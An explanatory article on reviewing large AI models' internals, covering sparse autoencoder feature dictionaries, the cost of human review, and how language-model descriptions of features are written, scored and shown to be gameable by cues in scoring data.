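# Reviewing the internals of large AI models when there is too much for people to inspect

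## What there is to review inside a large model

Interpretability is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies what a trained model has learned and how it produces its output, by examining the computation inside the model as well as its answers. Engineers design a language model's training procedure, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers the model computes with, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers try to recover the meaning afterwards by splitting the model's internal activity into parts and working out what each part responds to and what it does. A large model has thousands or millions of these parts, more than any research team can inspect.

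### Neurons and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, which a stack of layers rewrites until the last layer predicts the next token. These numbers are the model's activity. The layers contain neurons, small units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass on a single number. A neuron is active on a token when that number is well above zero.

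The simplest plan would be to read a model neuron by neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a neuron for which this would work. It is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher turns it up or down. But real neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a description of one tends to be a list of those concepts.

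The usual explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. If a model gives each concept one of these nearly separate directions, the concepts interfere with each other only a little, and each neuron helps represent many of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

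Whatever its cause, the mixing has led researchers to look for directions in a model's internal activity instead of neurons. A feature is a direction that some method has singled out as one unit, ideally standing for one concept. People or other models then have to work out which concept, if any, the direction stands for.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The most common method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on the recorded activity of the large one. Its task is to rewrite each list of numbers as a sum of a few features out of a large set. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as two equations:

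$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the model's activity on one token at one place in the network. The first equation is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature, and multiplying it by x measures how well the activity matches each row. The encoder then adds an offset b_enc and applies the function σ, which in the simplest version sets every negative result to zero. The result, f(x), is a list with one number per feature, and most of these numbers are zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's number, then adds up the results and a second offset to produce x̂, an approximation of x.

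Training minimizes both the squared difference between x and x̂, so that the autoencoder rebuilds the activity accurately, and a penalty on the numbers in f(x), so that it uses few active features. The network could reduce the penalty without using fewer features by making all its numbers tiny and its directions correspondingly long, which would leave x̂ unchanged. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevented this by multiplying each feature's penalty by the length of its direction. Other designs enforce sparsity more directly. Some keep only the 50 or 100 largest numbers, and others set a number to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for that feature.

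An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. A dictionary is much larger than the list of numbers it decomposes. Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B holds 2,304 numbers per token at each layer, so even a modest dictionary of 16,384 features has about seven times as many entries. Only a small fraction of the features are active on any given token. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity.

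Each feature comes out of this training as a direction and a serial number, with no label, so someone has to find out what it stands for. They usually start with activating examples, which are pieces of text or images on which the feature is active. For feature 31,164,353 of their largest dictionary, the Anthropic researchers looked at the 20 passages with the strongest activity and found mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder on text alone. The strongest examples suggest a meaning but don't prove it, so the researchers also checked weaker activity and tested whether turning a feature up changed the model's output in the expected way.

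### What an attribution graph shows

A dictionary lists a model's features but doesn't show how they work together. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE represents the activity at one place in the model, whereas the transcoder imitates the computation done by the blocks of neurons, so features in an early layer connect directly to features in later ones.

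In the researchers' worked example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented organisation, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each runs from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right position, then to a feature that promotes "DAG", and on to the output. The number on each arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. The numbers on the arrows into a feature add up to its activity before the threshold is applied. The word National has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by directing the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, and their method does not explain where attention goes.

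These graphs are a second mass of material to review. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph to the parts with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and it covers only one token of output on one prompt.

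### The size of the dictionaries

Most published research uses dictionaries of between 16,384 and 262,144 features. *DECODE* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing faulty descriptions of features, uses 16,384 features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The dictionaries that He and colleagues trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models have about 16,000 and 65,000 features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, at three places per layer, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 features. At four selected layers of each model, the dictionaries go up to about a million features. Google DeepMind (2025) reports training more than a trillion parameters in total for the release.

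Each dictionary covers one place in one model, so counting a single dictionary understates the total. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides a dictionary for every layer of seven models. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the dictionaries contain 81,920 features for each of 64 layers, or 5.2 million in total. The team trained the whole set twice, at two levels of sparsity.

The largest single dictionaries date from 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained one with 33,554,432 features, usually rounded to 34 million, and *Llama Scope* (2024) lists one with 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The largest total documented for one model since then appears to be over 40 million, from McDougall and colleagues, who in 2025 provided 262,144 features at each of three places in more than 50 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model. Also in 2025, Ameisen and colleagues extracted up to 30 million features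 across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Published dictionaries from 2026 are smaller. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, at the upper end, has dictionaries of up to 524,288 features.

The models under review have grown much larger. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* compares the 512-neuron model on which Anthropic developed the technique in 2023 with Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire trained an autoencoder on the larger model's activity over 3 billion tokens, but did not give the size of its dictionary of features. The Anthropic researchers found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary must be before the concept gets its own feature. A team that keeps its dictionary small enough to read therefore misses some rare concepts, which may be the ones it was looking for.

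### How long one reading would take

If a person needs 0.8 minutes per feature, about the speed measured among experts, reading a dictionary of 34 million features once takes about 453,000 hours. That is about 227 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year.

| Material | Features | Hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary, one layer | 16,384 | 218 | 0.1 |
| Wide dictionary in common use, one layer | 262,144 | 3,495 | 1.7 |
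| *Qwen-Scope*, all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model | 5.2 million | 70,000 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, all layers | 30 million | 400,000 | 200 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest dictionary | 34 million | 453,000 | 227 |

The last figure is too high in that it includes dead features, which a reviewer could skip. About 65% of the features in that dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Reviewing the remaining 12 million or so would still take about 79 person-years. Later training methods have largely eliminated dead features. The Qwen Team reports a negligible number in almost all its dictionaries, so a reviewer would have to read nearly every entry in them.

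The estimate is low in other respects. It doesn't include a second reader to catch the first one's mistakes, and the work must be redone when developers train a new model. It also covers only the dictionary, while much practical work involves finding which features were active in a transcript, the record of a conversation in which a model did something worrying. With 300 active features per token, a 1,000-token transcript yields 300,000 activations at a single layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a range of thousands to millions for even short transcripts, and adds that many of the features are "boring", tied to syntax or to particular words.

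One remedy in the same publication is to average the activity over a whole turn of the conversation before decomposing it, which leaves hundreds of features or fewer, however long the turn is. A language model acting as judge chose these features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for telling one turn from nine others, with 74% correct against 95% for ordinary features, because averaging blurs the specific phrases.

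### Counting what a review finds and what it misses

Any partial review needs a measure of how well it worked. The table below uses invented numbers for a dictionary of 16,384 features, 100 of which actually concern deception, and a review that reports 80 features as concerning deception.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really concerns deception | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Does not | 20 | 16,264 | 16,284 |
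| Total | 80 | 16,304 | 16,384 |

Completeness, usually called recall in machine learning, is the share of the real items of interest that the review finds, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The missed rate is one minus completeness, or 40%. Reliability, usually called precision, is the share of the reported items that are real, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. The share of correct verdicts is of little use when real items are rare. This review classifies 99.6% of the features correctly but still misses 40% of the real items.

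Reliability takes less time to measure than completeness, since a checker only has to look at the 80 reported features, which takes about an hour at 0.8 minutes each. Completeness depends on the 40 real items among the 16,304 that nobody has read. A checker who drew 400 of those at random would need more than five hours and could expect to find about one real item. A study can easily report good reliability and have no figure for what it missed.

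Researchers have three main ways to review this much material with limited human attention. In automatic description, a language model reads the passages that activate a feature and briefly describes what the feature responds to, so a person reads one sentence instead of twenty passages. Triage ranks or filters the items so that people read only some of them. Crowdsourcing divides the items among many volunteers or paid workers, usually with several people judging each one. These methods produce different errors. A wrong description can mislead everyone who relies on it, a bad filter hides items from all reviewers, and a crowd may agree on a mistake that an expert would have caught.

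Sky surveys are a useful comparison because astronomers faced the same problem earlier, with more data than the available people could inspect. The Galaxy Zoo project, for example, had hundreds of thousands of galaxies to classify. Astronomers handled the volume with machines, filters and crowds of volunteers. Some also measured completeness directly by adding artificial signals to the data and counting how many the search recovered.

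## Descriptions of features written and scored by language models

The standard pipeline for automatic description has three steps. Researchers first run the model under study over a large body of text and record where each feature is active. They then show some of a feature's activating examples to a second language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what the examples have in common. Finally, they give the description to a language model called the scorer, which is often the same model as the explainer. The scorer uses only the description to predict where the feature is active in texts the explainer didn't see. The better the predictions match the recorded activity, the higher the description scores.

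An explainer can nearly always find a phrase that fits the passages it was shown. Scoring the phrase on the separate set of texts guards against accidental fits, which should fail on new passages.

### The neurons of GPT-2 XL

The pipeline dates back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which studied neurons rather than features from a sparse autoencoder. GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. According to the summary in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron was most active.

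Their scoring method is simulation. GPT-4 reads the description and a text, and predicts how active the neuron is on every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activity:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here a_t is the neuron's true activity on token t, s_t is the simulated activity, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means the prediction is useless. A correlation ignores scale, so a simulation with every value at half its true strength still scores 1.

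The researchers also had a stricter test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activity inside GPT-2 XL with the simulated values and measures how much the model's output changes. This takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation as a proxy.

The scores were low. OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about one in 300, and said most of these were not very interesting. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the descriptions scored with the most confidence.

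The low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves, since many are polysemantic. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching layer 10 for directions that were easier to describe than single neurons. They alternated between writing a description of a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the simulated activity better. The average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. This increase is inflated because the search optimized the same score that it reported, but it suggested that directions were better units to describe than neurons.

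### How the examples shape the description

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the pipeline to sparse autoencoders and made it much cheaper. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where most of the team works, released the code as a library called Delphi. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists Delphi and OpenAI's method as the two dominant systems in current practice.

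The researchers studied Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their Gemma dictionaries have about 16,000 or 131,000 features each and cover all 42 layers, for a total of roughly 6.9 million features. The Llama dictionaries have up to 262,000 features each. The researchers recorded the features' activity over 10 million tokens of web text, in windows of 256 tokens.

This first step loses some features, because the explainer has no text from which to describe a feature without activating examples. In the 131,000-feature dictionaries, an average of 15% of features per layer were never active in the sample, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. The inactive share depends heavily on the text. It fell to 5% with windows of 1,024 tokens, and to 1% with a corpus closer to the dictionaries' own training data.

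For each remaining feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 examples of 32 tokens each. Markers surrounded the active tokens, and a list after each example gave their activation strengths. The short windows rule out good descriptions of features that track something over longer text, and the researchers left those features for later work.

The explainer's description depends on which 40 examples it sees. Bills and colleagues used the examples that activated the feature most strongly, which tend to be alike. For one Gemma feature, the explainer read the strongest examples and described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. When it read examples drawn from the whole range of activity, it added zones, cushions, the word "buff" and the television character Buffy. In a test of which texts activate the feature, the wider description was correct about 93% of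 the time and the narrow one 74%.

Weaker examples can also make a description worse. Another feature's strongest examples were about food and leftovers, and a description based on them scored 0.89. With weaker examples, the explainer produced only a vague remark about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, close to guessing. Over the whole test set, drawing examples from across the range gave slightly better scores than using the strongest, with medians of 0.77 and 0.73 on one of the measures described below. Showing the explainer 60 examples instead of 40 did not improve scores, and neither did asking it to reason step by step before answering.

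### Detection, worked by hand

Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with an easier task called detection scoring. The scorer reads a description and a handful of short texts, then judges whether each text activates the feature. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a description mainly has to be right about whether the feature is active at all.

Suppose that a feature has the description "words for positions in American football". The scorer reads 20 texts on which the feature is active and 20 on which it is not, in mixed order. It answers yes to 17 of the active texts and to 3 of the inactive ones. It is therefore right about 17 of the 20 active texts and 17 of the 20 inactive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates:

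$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{17}{20}+\frac{17}{20}\right) = 0.85$$

A scorer that labeled every text as active would be right about all the active texts and wrong about all the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Its plain accuracy would also be 0.5 here, but only because the two groups are the same size. In an early version from July 2024, EleutherAI used 50 active and 20 inactive texts, so the same scorer would have been right 71% of the time.

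With forty texts, the standard error of the score in this example is about 0.06, which is too large to distinguish a description with a true score of 0.85 from one with a true score of 0.80. For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature, which reduces the error to about 0.025. They took ten of the active texts from each tenth of the feature's range, so that a description had to account for weak activity as well as strong.

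The inactive texts are harder to choose. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. It has perfect completeness because it covers every active text, but it also covers many inactive ones. Detection should penalize this, but random inactive texts seldom contain "stop", so the broad description gets a nearly perfect score.

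One remedy is to pick inactive texts that resemble the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) adds up to 50 texts per feature on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also has two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write descriptions and test the other's, so the quirks of a single model acting as both explainer and scorer can't raise the score. Another weakness of these tests is that a simple rule can get a high score without using the description, as Chen (2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

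### Four other ways to score

Fuzzing is a similar test applied to individual tokens. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and has to say whether the marked tokens match the description. In some texts the marked tokens are those on which the feature was active, and in others they are randomly chosen.

A description can do well on one test and badly on the other. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature whose description, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer correctly matched a marked "is" to the description, but almost any English sentence has a linking verb, so the description didn't help identify which texts activate the feature. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the description names the right words but leaves out the context.

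Simulation is harder than either of the other two methods. The description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer can easily recognize a marked link, but in simulation it has to work out which parts of the link the feature is active on.

Surprisal scoring uses a language model's probabilities instead of its answers. The model computes how probable a text is after the description and after a placeholder, "various unrelated sentences". Compared with the placeholder, a good description should make texts that activate the feature more probable without changing the probability of other texts. Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the description and every text into lists of numbers, and the score measures how well the activating texts rank above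 the others by similarity to the description.

All of these test whether a description predicts when a feature is active. Intervention scoring tests whether it predicts what the feature does. The researchers let the model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up, and ask how much more plausible the description looks after the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\,[\log p(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\,[\log p(z \mid g)]\Big]$$

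Here x is a prompt, z is the description, i is a continuation with the feature turned up, g is a normal continuation, and p is the probability the scorer assigns to the description after reading the text. If the feature promotes words about reputation and is described that way, the altered text makes the description more probable, so S is positive. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat one word, which is trivial to describe, so scores are comparable only between interventions that change the output by the same amount.

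The reputation example is a real feature of Gemma 2 9B. It had a mediocre detection score of 0.6, because the texts that activate it have no simple property in common, but its effect on the output was clear. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Some features that seem impossible to describe from the texts that activate them can therefore be described by their effect on the output.

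### What the scores and the bill came to

On the 131,000-feature Gemma dictionaries, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A detection score of 0.74 means about 15 right answers out of 20, for active and inactive texts alike. Descriptions paired with features at random scored 0.51. A Llama dictionary with 262,000 features had the best scores, 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection. Neurons did much worse, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active on each token. Gemma's neurons scored 0.62 and 0.59, and Llama's scored barely above chance. These comparisons used several hundred features, although the pipeline described millions.

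On these two measures, language models now seem to describe features about as well as people do. A person's descriptions of 100 features had median scores of 0.75 and 0.74, almost the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Descriptions by a smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters scored 0.70 on both. The person's descriptions scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 against 0.29 for the larger Llama.

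Paulo and colleagues also had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well each of 81 descriptions fitted at least five texts. The table gives the rank correlation between those ratings and each automatic score. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the descriptions in the same order. The costs are for 100 texts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding. The last column scales these costs up to the 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

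| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per feature | Cost for 34 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $0.0068 | $230,000 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | $0.036 to $0.187 | $1.2 million to $6.4 million |
| Detection | 0.59 | $0.0059 | $200,000 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | not stated | not stated |
| Embedding | 0.32 | $0.0005 | $17,000 |

Simulation has two versions with different costs. The cheaper version predicts all tokens in one pass, but it needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't offer for their best models. The more expensive version predicts one token at a time. Neither version agreed with people better than fuzzing did, so there is little reason to pay for simulation on a whole dictionary. Embedding is cheap enough to use for removing the worst descriptions before running a better test on the rest.

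Writing descriptions costs far less than checking them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing them at $200 per million features, or $0.0002 each, about a thirtieth of the cost of one detection score. At that rate, describing a dictionary of 34 million features would cost about $6,800. A team on a small budget can therefore describe every feature but check only a sample, and readers can't tell from a description whether it was checked.

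*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* credits Delphi with a 150-fold reduction in cost. This matches EleutherAI's 2024 estimate that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. Part of the saving comes from using a cheaper model, since the same job would have cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Detection is 6 to 32 times cheaper than simulation when both use the same model and the same number of texts.

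### Agents that test rival descriptions

In the basic pipeline, the explainer gets one attempt, without feedback. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activity on them. An agent automates the whole cycle of proposing a description, designing a test and using the result to try again. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early example for image models, MAIA, which can generate and edit pictures to test what a neuron responds to. On artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

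Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built such a system for language models in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. For each candidate description, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It then ranks the candidates on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and checks where the top-ranked description is weakest before writing another. If two quite different descriptions score equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

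In a Gemma 2 model, revision corrected a feature description that had covered the subject of the examples but not their language. The original description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent wrote texts to match it, and the feature was no more active on them than on the controls. The revised description was informal French phrasing in discussions of technology. On texts written to fit this description, the feature's average activity was 2.5 standard deviations above the controls.

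The overall results don't clearly show that revising the descriptions improves them. The researchers compared the first description of each feature with up to four revisions and counted how often a revision scored best. This happened for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if there were five equally good descriptions, one of the four revisions would score best about 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure. GPT-4o mini is well below it, and none of its four rounds of revision produced the best description as often as the original did. Comparing the original with only the final revision would have been a fairer test, ideally on a measure that the agent hadn't used to make its changes.

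The agent needed 13 calls to a language model and about three minutes per feature, compared with one call and seven seconds for a single description. With GPT-4o mini, the cost rose from $0.0002 to $0.0061, about the price of one detection score in the table above. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project 12 cents per feature with the much stronger GPT-5.4. That is probably too low, because the same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of what they measured. At 12 cents each, 34 million features would cost about $4 million, so agents with strong models are practical for selected features but not yet for whole dictionaries of that size.

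### Descriptions of what a feature does

A feature's role may be hard to infer from the texts on which it is active, as the reputation feature showed. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of describing a feature by its effect. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's last layer into a score for every token. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest results and suppresses those with the lowest. The second turns the feature up on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer then writes a description from the list of tokens.

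The researchers compared the methods with two tests, one for a feature's input side and one for its output side. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group activated the feature more. In the output test, a judge model was given three sets of generated text, one made with the feature turned up and two with other features turned up, and had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

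Descriptions written from activating examples usually did better on the input test, and those written from effects did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 dictionaries, the judge picked the right text 49% of the time with the usual descriptions and 56% with those from the matrix multiplication. In Gemma 2, giving the explainer both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

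Sometimes a feature's two descriptions, one of the text that activates it and one of the words it promotes, make sense only together. For example, one feature is active on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, the descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The researchers compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features, the second completed or generalized the first for 46, and the two had no clear relation for 13.

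Describing features by their effects also covers some that the usual pipeline skips. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that were listed as dead, using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activity, but only 9% of those from its blocks of neurons. In most of the successful cases, a single token was enough. To save time, a reviewer might skip features listed as dead, and so miss working ones that the sample text did not activate.

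These methods can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, show roughly how many features this leaves out. They read features from the model's weights alone, with no text and no explainer, and counted a feature as meaningful if its top ten tokens clearly belonged together. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. That share depends on thresholds set by hand, but the features that passed did have the predicted effect. When the researchers switched one off, the score of its main token changed more than it did for a matched feature that had failed, in 88% to 100% of pairs depending on the layer and model. The other features may affect the model in other ways. Some steer its attention, for example, which a list of promoted words would not reveal.

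The newest systems combine both kinds of description with an agent. In *From Input to Output* (2026), the agent describes what activates each feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related, and each of these statements is scored separately. The input score uses some texts that fall just outside the description and so should not activate the feature. The output score deducts points when the description lists words as promoted that the feature actually suppresses.

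### Explainers that read the feature directly

All the explainers so far read text or lists of tokens. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, published in August, trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. They give the model a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and at one layer they add the feature's direction to the model's activity on part of that prompt:

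$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here h is the activity on one token, v̂ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, n̄ is the average size of the activity on that part of the prompt, and α is the strength, normally 0.2. The later layers process the altered activity, and the model writes its answer. Training adjusts only these later layers. It uses up to 48,000 features and their existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

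Once trained, the model can describe a new feature from one short prompt, without activating examples. This avoids running the original model over millions of tokens for every new dictionary.

Without training, Google's Gemma 3 27B produced a description that agreed with Neuronpedia's for under 3% of features. After training on 48,000 examples, it did so for 52% of a random sample of features that met the same quality standard as the training data, and for 81% of a group of low-numbered features, which the dictionary's own training gives priority. Smaller models did worse (the 1-billion-parameter version reached at most 20% on the random sample), and so did explainers for later layers. Agreement was 64% on a second dictionary for the same layer, with no further training.

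Agreement is a weaker measure than the scores above. Another language model judged whether two descriptions matched, and the Neuronpedia description was also an explainer's guess from activating examples, so a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. For one feature, the Neuronpedia description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new explainer wrote "forever". The most active token was "forever" in every example, so the new description was more exact. The test features had also passed a filter for clear and consistent descriptions, so the results don't show how well the explainer does on the features that are hardest to describe. Meng and colleagues warn that the explainer may have learned the errors in its training descriptions, and they advise checking its output independently before relying on it.

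## Do the scores show that a description is right?

A high fuzzing or detection score means the scorer's answers mostly matched the feature's recorded activity. It is evidence for the description only if the scorer needed the description to give those answers. In October 2026, Chen tested this on scores that Neuronpedia had already stored, and found that simple rules that didn't use the description could match the recorded activity better than the scorers did.

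### Rules that ignore the description

Chen's main data are 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In each run, a language model (nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B) judged 25 short texts with some tokens marked. The feature was active on 20 texts and inactive on the other five.

Neuronpedia cuts each active text to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activity, so the peak is on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of these texts. Fuzzing marks the active tokens, so it nearly always marks the centre token. In the inactive texts, a random number generator chooses which tokens to mark, but the software resets it to the same starting value each time. The marks therefore fall in the same places in every inactive text, and almost never on the centre.

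A scorer can therefore ignore the description and answer yes if the centre token has a mark and no if it doesn't. This rule reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the stored language-model scorers averaged 0.838.

The 0.979 depends partly on marks that Chen reconstructed. The stored runs contain the texts, the feature's activity and the scorer's answers, but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. The stored activity determines the marks in the active texts and the number of marks in the inactive texts. Only the positions of the marks in the inactive texts depend on the inferred starting value.

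If those positions were truly random, the centre rule would score 0.880. An inactive text has 3.6 marks on average among its 17 tokens, so the centre token would be marked in about a fifth of these texts, and the rule would be wrong on them. The rule would beat the stored scorer in 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily happen by chance.

A second rule uses only the number of marks, not their positions. The software marks only the strongly active tokens in active texts, an average of 1.9 per text, but it bases the number of marks in inactive texts on all active tokens. Answering yes whenever a text has a different number of marks from the inactive ones scores 0.969, so the main finding holds even if the reconstructed positions are wrong.

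There is a limit to how well any rule of this kind can do. Let q₊ be the share of active texts for which a rule gives the answer yes, and q₋ the share of inactive texts for which it does. Balanced accuracy (BA) is then:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(q_+ + 1 - q_-) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + q_+ - q_-) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the marks in the two groups. It is the largest possible difference between the share of active texts and the share of inactive texts that meet the same condition on their marks, such as "the centre has one". If every combination of marks is equally common in both groups, TV is 0 and every rule based on marks scores 0.5, the same as guessing. If no combination appears in both groups, TV is 1 and a perfect rule exists. A score of 0.979 requires a TV of at least 0.958, so the marks almost completely separate the two groups.

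The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to give each inactive text the marks of a randomly chosen active text for the same feature. Chen derived this method but didn't build a test with it.

Other software has different cues. The current version of Delphi doesn't centre its texts by default, but it marks the same position in every inactive text. Only 4.3% of active texts have a mark there, so a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Neuronpedia's newer runs for 12 Gemma features use longer texts in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule's score drops to 0.552. A rule that counts marks still scores 0.981 on these runs, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers.

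OpenAI's simulation data from 2023 have no marks, but they list the five texts with the strongest activity first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and none in the others gives an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it couldn't have used this cue.

### What happens without the cue

The scorers may not have used the marks in this way either. In a few fuzzing texts, the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Three language models accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 active texts that had no mark on the centre, and all three rejected the five inactive texts that had one. These texts are too few to settle the question. The scorers also tended to do better on features where counting marks worked well (rank correlation of about 0.3). Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks.

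To test scorers without the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token texts from web pages for 49 of the features and put the peak at a random position. On these texts, the best single rule for predicting every feature's activity from position alone had a correlation of only 0.015 with the true activity. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its simulations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activity with the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions between features. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Each scorer used the same texts in both conditions, so the difference must come from the descriptions, which therefore contain information about the features that a scorer can use.

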